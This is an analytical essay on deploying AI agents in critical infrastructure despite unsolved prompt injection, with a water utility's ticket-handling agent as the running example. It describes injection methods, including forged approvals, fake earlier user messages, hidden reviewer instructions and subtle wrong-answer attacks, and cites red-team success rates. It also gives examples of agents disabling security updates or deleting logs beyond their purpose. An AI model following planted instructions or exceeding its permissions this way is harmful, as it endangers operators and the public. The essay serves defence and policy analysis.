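# Should AI agents run critical infrastructure while prompt injection remains unsolved?

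## What is being decided

Suppose a water utility wants to use an AI agent on its maintenance tickets, in which field crews, contractors and equipment suppliers report faults such as a hot bearing or a stuck valve. The agent could summarise the night's tickets for the shift engineer. It could also propose pump settings, such as a lower speed for the pump with the hot bearing, and let the engineer decide whether to enter them. Or it could change the settings itself. All three versions might use the same model and read the same tickets. But a misleading summary wastes the engineer's time or, at worst, hides a fault for a while, whereas a wrong setting sent straight to a pump can burst a main or leave a district without water pressure.

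Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such an agent will ignore instructions an attacker has written into a ticket. The utility therefore has to decide whether to wait for a fix, allow some versions of the agent and forbid others, or treat the danger like any other operating risk. Operators of power grids, telephone networks, banks and cloud services face the same choice.

### Agents, infrastructure and planted instructions

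An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which generates text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual loop. A program sends a prompt to the model, carries out the action the output specifies, such as a database query or a command, and adds the result to the next prompt. The tools limit what the agent can do, because text can't operate a pump by itself. A program that summarises tickets is a borderline case. It is hardly an agent if it gives the model a fixed batch and prints the result, but it becomes one if the model chooses which records to open next.

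Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger life, the economy or security. It includes the computing systems that other systems depend on. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves.

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It looks similar to SQL injection, a once widespread weakness in which text typed into a web form reaches the database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it takes in all its text as one sequence and predicts what comes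 next, regardless of who wrote each part.

An injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker plants the instructions in material the model reads while working, in which case the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. At the water utility, the attacker could be a dishonest contractor, or someone with a contractor's stolen password, who plants the instructions in a ticket. If the attack succeeds and the agent acts for the attacker, the agent has been hijacked. A hijacked agent might send the wrong setting, stop using a tool the engineers rely on, or pass the plant's network diagrams to an outsider.

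Some attacks contain nothing that looks like a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) discusses an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether that is true. A ticket could likewise falsely state that the shift supervisor has cleared a pump to run above its normal pressure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count such false context as prompt injection, and a utility should as well, because a false approval can lead an agent to run the pump at the wrong pressure just as an injected command can.

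Prompt injection is one kind of adversarial input, which is any input designed to make a model err. Other kinds include manipulated sensor data and images. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. A utility that uses a camera and a model to read old dial gauges would be vulnerable in a similar way. Some of this danger exists without AI, since a falsified pressure signal can also mislead a conventional controller. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail.

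### Robustness is not reliability

Reliability concerns failures that happen by accident. Suppose an agent misreads one ticket in ten thousand because of its odd wording. A utility that receives thirty tickets a day will get such a ticket about once a year, probably on an unremarkable day. An attacker who searches for that wording and finds it can exploit the same flaw every morning, or save it for the hottest week of summer. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction between average-case and worst-case performance, and they note that systems tuned for accuracy alone tend to be less robust.

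Some standard safety engineering practices are less effective against prompt injection. A spare pump from a different maker adds a lot of safety because the two pumps seldom break in the same hour, but two agents built on the same model may both follow the same planted sentence. A second model that monitors the first gives less protection than its own error rate suggests if the two tend to fail on the same inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues mention as a weakness of LLM-based detectors. A year of trouble-free operation is also weak evidence of safety unless somebody was attacking the system during that year.

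An AI agent can do the same damage with or without an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in May 2026 by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they force restarts. In another example, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

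Solving prompt injection would solve only part of the problem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, lists prompt injection as a cybersecurity risk and invented answers as a reliability problem. The agencies strongly advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions in operational technology, and they do so on reliability grounds. Even if an agent fully resisted prompt injection, a water plant operator could still have good reason not to let it control chlorine dosing.

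### Where an agent sits

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges its devices and networks in levels from the machinery up to the head office. The table follows CISA's version, with the water utility added. CISA combines levels 4 and 5 and lists the last two AI uses under both. Operators who separate them usually put a site's business systems in level 4 and the corporate network in level 5.

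| Level | What sits there | At the water utility | An AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators that touch the physical process | Pressure sensor, pump motor | Readings supply training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small dedicated computers that regulate a process automatically | The controller that holds a pump at its set speed | A lightweight model inside the controller detects anomalies |
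| 2: local supervisory | Screens and control systems for one process or line | The operator's display for one pumping station | A model looks for early signs of equipment faults and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee the whole site, and archives of its data | Years of flow and vibration records | A model predicts which pump will need maintenance |
| 4: site business systems | Planning, scheduling, work orders | The maintenance tickets | An LLM or agent streamlines work between engineers and business staff |
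| 5: enterprise network | Corporate IT | Email, purchasing, finance | A model compares OT and IT data to detect threats |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, while LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the lower levels. Predictive models that read numbers from sensors can be misled by falsified readings, but not by text in a ticket. LLMs mostly handle documents and emails, at some distance from physical equipment such as pumps.

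The summarising agent fits this pattern because it reads and writes at level 4. The agent that changes settings does not, because it reads outsiders' text at level 4 and sends values to equipment at levels 1 and 2. Text written by a contractor could therefore affect a pump, despite the boundaries that the utility's engineers set up to prevent this. The proposing agent creates the same path, but with a person between the agent and the equipment. For prompt injection, an agent's own level matters less than the distance between the least trusted thing it reads and the most dangerous thing it can change.

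The Purdue model describes computing infrastructure poorly. It places a physical process at the bottom and office systems on top, with a border between them that engineers can guard. A cloud provider also has physical machines and cooling, but its large outages usually come from bad configuration changes, which staff make through software on ordinary networks. An agent that keeps servers running may read error logs, which can contain text from any customer, and may also have permission to restart or reconfigure machines in many regions. Telecom networks are similar, since a faulty routing change can cut off callers even when no equipment near them is damaged. In a payment system, the dangerous action is a transfer, which may be hard to reverse. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. In their example, an attacker compromises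 a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under a trusted identity.

The other systems also depend on these. Some operators run their supervisory control systems in the cloud, and a utility that does so can lose its control screens if a provider's agent goes wrong, even if the utility allows no agents on its own premises. The comparison between what an agent reads and what it can change applies to all of these systems, although the numbered levels do not.

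### Three possible answers

A gate is a condition that an operator must meet before putting an agent to a given use. The strictest policy is an absolute gate, which bars agents from critical infrastructure until adversarial robustness is solved. It is easy to state and audit, and it spares regulators from judging thousands of designs. It also depends heavily on how "agent" is defined. If the ticket summariser counts as an agent, the utility must switch it off, even though its summaries go only to an engineer's inbox. If it does not count, vendors will have a reason to describe more products as summarisers.

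A gate for each use makes the condition depend on what the agent can do. David C comes close to this position, arguing that prompt injection leaves a residual risk, one that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place, and that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor place for an LLM. The same article suggests sizing the risk by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call, then asking what the worst result would be. For the ticket summariser, the utility might require only that the agent has no connection to OT. For the version that proposes settings, it might also require the engineer to check each proposal against readings that no ticket author can alter. The version that acts alone would need containment, meaning limits enforced outside the model that hold even after a hijack, such as a controller that rejects any speed outside a safe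 range.

The remaining option is to set no special condition for deploying agents. The operator enters hijacking in its risk register beside floods, strikes and stolen passwords, spends what seems proportionate on safeguards, and accepts the risk that is left. An operator could choose this without being careless, since utilities already run software with unknown flaws, and CISA and its partners write that "risk cannot be reduced to zero".

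A gate for each use and ordinary risk acceptance are easy to confuse because they lead to the same decision in routine cases, but they can lead to different decisions when the benefit is large. Suppose an agent that sets pump speeds would cut a utility's electricity bill by a tenth but fails the gate's condition because the controllers are too old to enforce limits. A gate would rule out the agent until the utility replaced the controllers, whereas under ordinary risk acceptance managers could weigh the saving against the expected loss and approve it. Official guidance includes elements of both approaches. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and also to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. Vassilev and colleagues hold that mitigations must be in place before AI enters critical domains, but they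 don't recommend a tolerable level of risk because that depends on the application.

### What "solved" could mean

A blanket ban on AI agents running critical infrastructure would last until prompt injection is solved, so its duration depends on what counts as a solution. Case-by-case approval can use the same standards but apply them only to one agent in one job.

The most demanding standard is a proof that no attack works, and such proofs now exist for some designs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted, with a separate monitor that allows or denies each tool call. It compares each agent with a hypothetical twin that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the twin. One theorem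 covers a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. This makes every plan secure in this sense, however the model interprets the text, provided that each injection triggers a single call and that the points at which the model follows injected instructions do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. Dongol checked the theory by computer, along with verdicts for 25 small example agents, some secure and some not.

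For a water utility the exclusions matter as much as the theorem. The property concerns leaks of information. Dongol leaves out hijacks in which the agent acts without leaking anything, and a wrong pump speed is exactly such a case. Agents whose model chooses every call are outside the theory too, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. The rule would suit the summariser, which can lose its outgoing tools once it opens the first ticket and still do its job. An agent that must set pumps after reading tickets would lose the one tool it exists to use. (As Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call is perfectly secure by this measure.)

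Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that a complete solution is out of reach for more open-ended agents. An attacker can falsely claim whatever would make an action proper, such as a supervisor's approval, and the agent has no evidence at that moment to tell the false claim from a true one. It must either accept such claims and let the attack through or reject them all, including the honest ones. The argument depends on this lack of evidence. If the utility records approvals in a signed register and the agent may rely on nothing else, a false approval in a ticket has no effect, though the agent will also ignore true approvals that nobody registered. The argument therefore does not rule out proofs about narrow agents that act only on what they can verify. It is a reason not to wait for a general-purpose agent that can read anything and never go wrong, and an absolute gate that demands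 one may amount to a permanent ban.

A measured attack success rate below a threshold is an easier standard to meet. Testers attack the agent many times, and it passes if a small enough share of the attacks succeed. But that share depends on the test as much as on the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, which the organisers wrote with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Eighteen involved tools for fields such as shopping, health care, finance and home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and the rest involved agents working through web interfaces. The listed domains do not include industrial control. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that studies of defences differ in their agents, attack sets and success criteria, and that the evidence shows partial risk reduction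 but no general solution. The choice of attack can also change the measured rate greatly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that fixed attacks against an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while attacks that manipulated context and adapted succeeded 96.7% of the time.

Even a trustworthy attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts and a more than 99% chance in five hundred. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which improves their chances, while an operator who notices the failures can stop further attempts. A usable threshold would therefore specify how many attempts the attacker gets,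 how much the attacker knows about the defences, and which action counts as success. The action matters because a rate that is tolerable for an agent summarising tickets would be far too high for one controlling a dosing pump.

Under a parity standard, an agent must be no easier to deceive than the person who does the job today. The argument is that the utility then adds no new risk, and society already accepts the existing one. People fall for forged approvals too, and a clerk who processes refunds might well pay because of the email about the head of department. One could test for parity by giving clerks the 4,200 pairs of emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built and gave to models. The emails in each pair differ in a single clause, and one claims an authority that the other does not. Agents would probably do better than clerks on some attacks and worse on others. Few clerks would obey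 a line of hidden text in a CV, but a tired one might miss a false reference number that software would check instantly.

Even if AI agents were deceived no more often than people, they could still pose a greater risk. A deceived clerk makes one mistake at human speed, and a colleague may notice. If a hundred utilities run the same model, an injected instruction that works at one may work at all of them on the same night. A parity standard for infrastructure would therefore have to compare both how often deception succeeds and how much harm one successful deception can do across every site that shares the model.

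## How often attacks on agents succeed

By the second half of 2026, the most resistant AI models rarely followed a single planted instruction. In one test, about one in 500 ready-made attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in July. But when Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, it succeeded at least once on 13 of them. A water utility that wants to use such a model has to work out which result is closer to its own situation. That depends mostly on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much the attacker learns from each.

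### Why the weakness persists

Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the user's text separately to fill the blank. The database never treats that text as a command, whatever it contains. David C points out that this removes the cause of the confusion between data and commands, and that language models have no equivalent.

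A language model receives the developer's instructions, the engineer's request and the contractor's ticket as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Developers can label the ticket as untrusted and train the model to give labelled text less weight. This helps, but the labels are also tokens, and the training creates a strong but not absolute tendency to discount the text they mark. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to this shared context, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text and compete with it for the model's attention.

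David C prefers to class prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they lack themselves. Programmers can usually fix such a problem, for instance by making the program check whom it is acting for. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no such fix is available for them, and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. Filters that block known phrases do this poorly because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

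According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites, and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. Companies are likewise building language models into their products before a fix for prompt injection exists.

Nobody can guarantee the model's behaviour from the way it is built, but this does not set a minimum failure rate. The model could fail once in ten attacks or once in ten million. Training has already lowered the rate substantially.

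Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof that supports pessimism and would still hold if agents' architecture changed. They consider two situations that look identical to the agent after it has verified everything it can. For example, in one, the shift supervisor really has cleared a pump to run at higher pressure, and in the other, an attacker has invented the clearance. Because the agent observes the same thing in both situations, it must act with the same probability, r, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability r and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − r. These two error rates add to 1, so reducing either one raises the other by the same amount.

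The right value of r depends on the stakes. Suppose a share a of these unverifiable clearances are false, acting on a true one brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one does harm H. Acting is worthwhile on average only if (1 − a)B is greater than aH. It seems plausible that a burst main would do a thousand times as much harm as a slightly faster repair would do good. In that case, the agent should refuse if more than about one clearance in a thousand is false. For a meeting confirmation, the harm and benefit might be similar, so the agent could accept most claims.

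The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on the system and on what the agent can verify, and they argue, but do not prove, that the ambiguity will become common as agents gain autonomy. An engineer who had only the ticket would face the same trade-off, although an engineer would probably call the supervisor to check. So a better model can get better at ignoring a command hidden in a ticket, but it can't get better at recognising a well-made false clearance without better evidence.

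### What developers report

AI companies publish safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Participants in a competition wrote the attacks, and the testers kept those that worked well across several models. The attacks covered 28 scenarios in which agents wrote code, called tools or operated a computer through its screen. The attackers tried to cause harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments.

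Single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference did not favour Claude. Anthropic warned against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because it was one of the competition's targets and some of the attacks were therefore made for it.

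OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts for Gray Swan attacks on Astra with safeguards switched on. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, while Anthropic used 1,130 from one. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both documents, at 27.0% in OpenAI's and 20.0% in Anthropic's, which gives some idea of how much the choice of attacks and settings can matter. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's tests, and Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. These ratios may not be comparable either, because there is no particular reason to expect the ratio between two models to stay the same when the attacks change.

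OpenAI also ran an internal test in which Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injections. The high score is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar kinds of attackers. In another OpenAI test, agents given a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. This matters to operators who plan to run several agents together, since each agent may read what the others write.

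A model can learn to resist a fixed set of known attacks and still fall for new ones, as Anthropic itself notes. Its card therefore includes tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that revises its attacks when they fail. Shade had practised on the same coding tasks against earlier models, and it practised directly on the computer-use test cases. The safeguards in these tests were probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag likely injections before the model acts.

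The table gives the main results. In the adaptive tests, Opus 5 used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. The table includes older figures for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, because they show most clearly how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attacker's success |
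|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 fixed attacks; coding, tools, computer use | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 fixed attacks; coding, tools, computer use | 1 | Off | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same attacks | 15 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive attacks; coding | 200 per task | Off | 13 of 40 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive attacks; coding | 200 per task | On | 4 of 40 tasks |
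| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive attacks; computer use | 200 per task | Off or on | 1 of 14 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |

Small differences in the adaptive tests mean little. When the testers turned the probes on for another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, the number of coding tasks in which Shade's attacks succeeded rose from 8 to 11 out of 40, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly. The probes presumably did not weaken the model. With only a few dozen successes in total, a handful of lucky attempts can change the count by that much.

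The large differences between models are harder to dismiss. Without safeguards, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 on the coding tasks and 0.56% against Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its users less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists injected instructions may still help a dishonest employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both released more models in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out less than eleven weeks after the Astra card. An operator therefore needs the figures for the exact version it will run, and needs to check them again whenever the vendor changes that version.

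### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k, assuming the attempts are independent. Published results show that this assumption can be far from true.

A single attack on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% by the eighth attempt and 99% by the 24th. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so the attempts were clearly not independent.

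A likely reason is that some tasks are more vulnerable than others. If attacks never succeed on half of an agent's tasks and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time, the average success rate is 1%, from which the formula predicts a 63% chance of success within a hundred attempts. The true chance is about 43%, and it can never exceed 50% however many attempts the attacker makes, because attempts on the safe half always fail. In general, if q varies between tasks, applying the formula to the average q overestimates the chance of success, because (1 − q)^k is a convex function of q.

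The computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 tasks and succeeded about 15 times, or 0.54%. All the successes came from one task, where the rate must have been about 7.5% per attempt. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine tasks would have had at least one success. The 0.54% average therefore doesn't describe any single task. A utility that deploys one agent for one job is in effect choosing a single task, and it won't know whether that task is like the vulnerable one or the other 13 until somebody attacks that particular agent.

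This is also why nobody can confidently extend a published figure to more attempts. The figure for Opus 5 is 2.0% within 15 attempts. If 2% of cases are vulnerable, the rest are immune, and 15 attempts are enough to find the vulnerable ones, then a thousand attempts will still succeed only about 2% of the time. If instead the attempts are independent, a thousand of them amount to 66.7 batches of 15, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.98^66.7, or about 74%. The true chance could be anywhere between the two, or above 74% if the attacker learns from failures, since later attempts would then be more likely to succeed.

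A test in which every attack fails does not rule out a low success rate. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in the constrained coding environment. If attempts were independent and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a test of that size would still record no successes 82% of the time, and an attacker who made a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, and that result would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried.

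How many attempts would a real attacker get? Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know exactly how the target is set up and each failure makes detection more likely. At the water utility, a contractor who files three tickets a week could make about 150 attempts a year. Strange tickets might attract attention well before that. David C makes a related suggestion, that operators log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failures could reveal the early stages. Attempts also count only if the agent reads them. (For its browser tests, Anthropic chose 129 environments in which the agent always sees the attack, whereas a real planted page may never get a visit.)

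But anyone can rent access to most of these models, build an imitation of the ticket system and rehearse an attack in private until it works. The utility then sees one attempt, so the number of failures it observes is a poor guide to the number of attempts behind a success. Whether that attempt succeeds depends on how well the attack transfers from the imitation to the real system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested transfer between models by taking the emails that worked best against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sending them unchanged to other models. The emails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models are now old, and the attacker in the test knew the developer's instructions to the assistant, which an outsider might not.

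### What adaptive and unfamiliar attacks find

Independent researchers have repeatedly found that defences perform worse than they did in their designers' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, for most of which the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. By tuning their attacks to each defence, they raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

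One explanation is that designers test their defences against easy attacks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers on prompt injection published up to October 2025. Of the 37 about attacks, 14 used automated search to find text that works, yet designers of defences were testing mainly against handwritten templates. Wang and colleagues then tested eight defences and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Some that appeared secure achieved their scores by making the agent ignore its surroundings, which makes them unsuitable for agents that need to react to those surroundings.

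Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured a 96.7% success rate for a capable, adaptive attacker against an email assistant, though how far this generalises depends on the details of the test. In each of 150 scenarios, the user had asked the assistant only to read and summarise email. A second language model wrote emails to make the assistant send a reply anyway, with up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three separate runs. The first email worked 61.4% of the time. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant mistook for real permission.

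However, the forbidden action was minor (sending an unrequested acknowledgement), and a model might be more suspicious of a request to open a valve. When the attacker had to use persuasion without forging quotes or claiming prior agreement, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as rough because the attacking model sometimes broke the rules and claimed agreement anyway.

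They also tested two injection detectors from Meta, which did about as well as guessing at telling emails that falsely claimed authority from neutral ones. SecAlign, an open model specially trained to resist injected commands, sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary model it was based on. Training it to resist one kind of injection had apparently made it worse at resisting another. In another test, a colleague's message contained one request that the assistant was allowed to carry out and one that it was not. GPT-5.2 carried out both in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%, even though no attacker was involved. When the user stated explicitly that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for GPT-5.4. Such an instruction is easy to add and worked rather well here, although nobody was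 trying to get around it.

Tests can also miss failures because of the goal they give the attacker. Many benchmarks test whether planted text can make a model abandon its task and do something unrelated. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether it can make the model do its task slightly wrong. In one example, an assistant drafts a workshop announcement from notes, and the attacker wants it to say 11 a.m. instead of 10 a.m. The rest of the announcement stays correct, so it shows no obvious sign of a hijack.

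Gong and colleagues tested seven models against attacks that tried to plant errors in their work, with three attempts per task on ten sets of language tasks and two sets of agent tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the model didn't make the same error without it. Every model did worse than on the usual tests, where the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's request. On the language tasks, the attacks succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often. SecAlign failed 36.7% of these tests, compared with 3.2% of the usual ones. The attacks were not adaptive, but the model that wrote them had the user's request and a correct answer, which is more information than many attackers would have.

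This may be the most relevant of the studies for a water utility. An attacker can damage a pump by getting the agent to recommend a speed slightly above the safe one, which is harder to notice than an agent printing nonsense or emailing strangers because it looks like any other recommendation. A vendor that quotes a low attack success rate should be able to say whether its tests included attacks meant to produce plausible wrong answers.

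The security company PromptArmor has a benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, that uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. If this is right, though, the model got a perfect score on every other known benchmark even though attackers can hijack it.

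### Industrial systems and false sensor readings

These tests took place in code repositories, email, browsers and office software. The ticket summariser is similar enough to an email assistant for the results to be informative. None of the tested agents closely resembles one that sets pump speeds, and attacks on that agent could succeed either less or more often. Far fewer people can write a maintenance ticket than can put up a web page, and a pump has a known safe range, so an absurd setting is easy to recognise. But operators' tickets also contain things an office assistant would never see, such as temporary permissions to bypass an alarm, and a model with little experience of such language may be a poor judge of which ones are normal. The only good way to measure the success rate is to attack a copy of the actual agent connected to a simulated plant.

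Sensor data needs separate tests, because an attacker can mislead a controller with numbers alone. The problem is older than AI agents. Power grid operators estimate the state of the network from many meter readings. In simplified form, the readings z equal Hx plus noise, where x is the true state and the matrix H describes how the network is connected. Software finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if they differ too much from Hx̂. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can choose any c and add Hc to the readings, which shifts the estimate by exactly c but leaves the mismatch unchanged, so the attack doesn't trigger the alarm.

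The attacker needs to know H and control enough meters, which is much harder than writing a ticket. But an attacker who meets both conditions can calculate the attack in advance instead of guessing and retrying, so success rates over repeated attempts offer the defender little reassurance.

Controllers that learn from data have a further weakness, since small changes to their inputs can cause large changes in what they do. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) with programs that had learned to play Atari games. Changes to the screen too small for a person to notice made the programs play far worse, and some attacks worked even when the attacker had no access to the program's internals. In a treatment plant, unlike a game, pressures and flows obey physical laws, so an engineer can check the readings against each other. This only helps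 if at least some of the instruments are out of the attacker's reach, because a set of readings can be consistent and still be false, as the grid example shows.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

People plant instructions hoping that an AI system will read them. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers online, by authors at 14 institutions, containing hidden text that told AI reviewers to write only positive reviews or to leave out criticism. The authors needed no special skill, and some of them may not have thought of it as an attack.

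Finds like this show that injections are in circulation, but not how often they succeed. Nobody knows how many AI systems read those papers or how many followed the injected instructions. Most failed attacks go unnoticed, and a company may not recognise a successful one or may prefer not to disclose it. A low number of known incidents at power and water companies would also be weak evidence at present of how well their agents resist attack, because attackers have had few such agents to target.

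Even a published incident can be hard to interpret. Suppose thieves rob a payment company, partly by hijacking one of its AI agents. The size of the loss wouldn't show how much the hijack contributed, because the thieves might have managed the same step with a stolen password or a bribed employee. The hijack might not have involved prompt injection either, since an intruder with the right login can give the agent orders directly. A utility would need to know how the thieves took control of the agent, and how many of their attempts failed first, to learn anything from the case about how likely an attack on its own agents is to succeed.

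## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Containment limits the harm from hijacks that better models fail to prevent. Engineers can check most containment measures without predicting how a model will respond to an attack. They assume the worst case, as David C recommends, in which the attacker controls the agent's tools, and work out what the surrounding software and equipment would still allow the attacker to do.

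Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turned this assumption into a design rule. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose deliberately limiting what agents can do.

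The assumption also simplifies testing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that skips the stage of fooling the model and inserts the attacker's tool call directly. It covers 609 pairs of user task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The result depends mainly on the enforcement around the model, so the number of attempts an attacker gets no longer matters. (Some inserted calls failed even without a defence, for example because the agent hadn't yet loaded the data that the attack was after.)

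Operators can build limits of this kind into the software around the model, into the network, and into the plant's own safety equipment.

### Separating the planner from the reader

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. It splits an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. A conventional program stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables. The privileged model can use a variable's name in its plan but never receives its contents.

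Suppose the shift engineer asks the agent to put every pump with a reported hot bearing on tomorrow's inspection list. The privileged model plans to fetch the night's tickets, have the quarantined model extract a pump number from each one that mentions a hot bearing, and add those numbers to the list. If a ticket also contains an instruction to email the plant's network diagrams to an outsider, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it has no email tool and can only return the wrong text. The program can reject anything that isn't a valid pump number.

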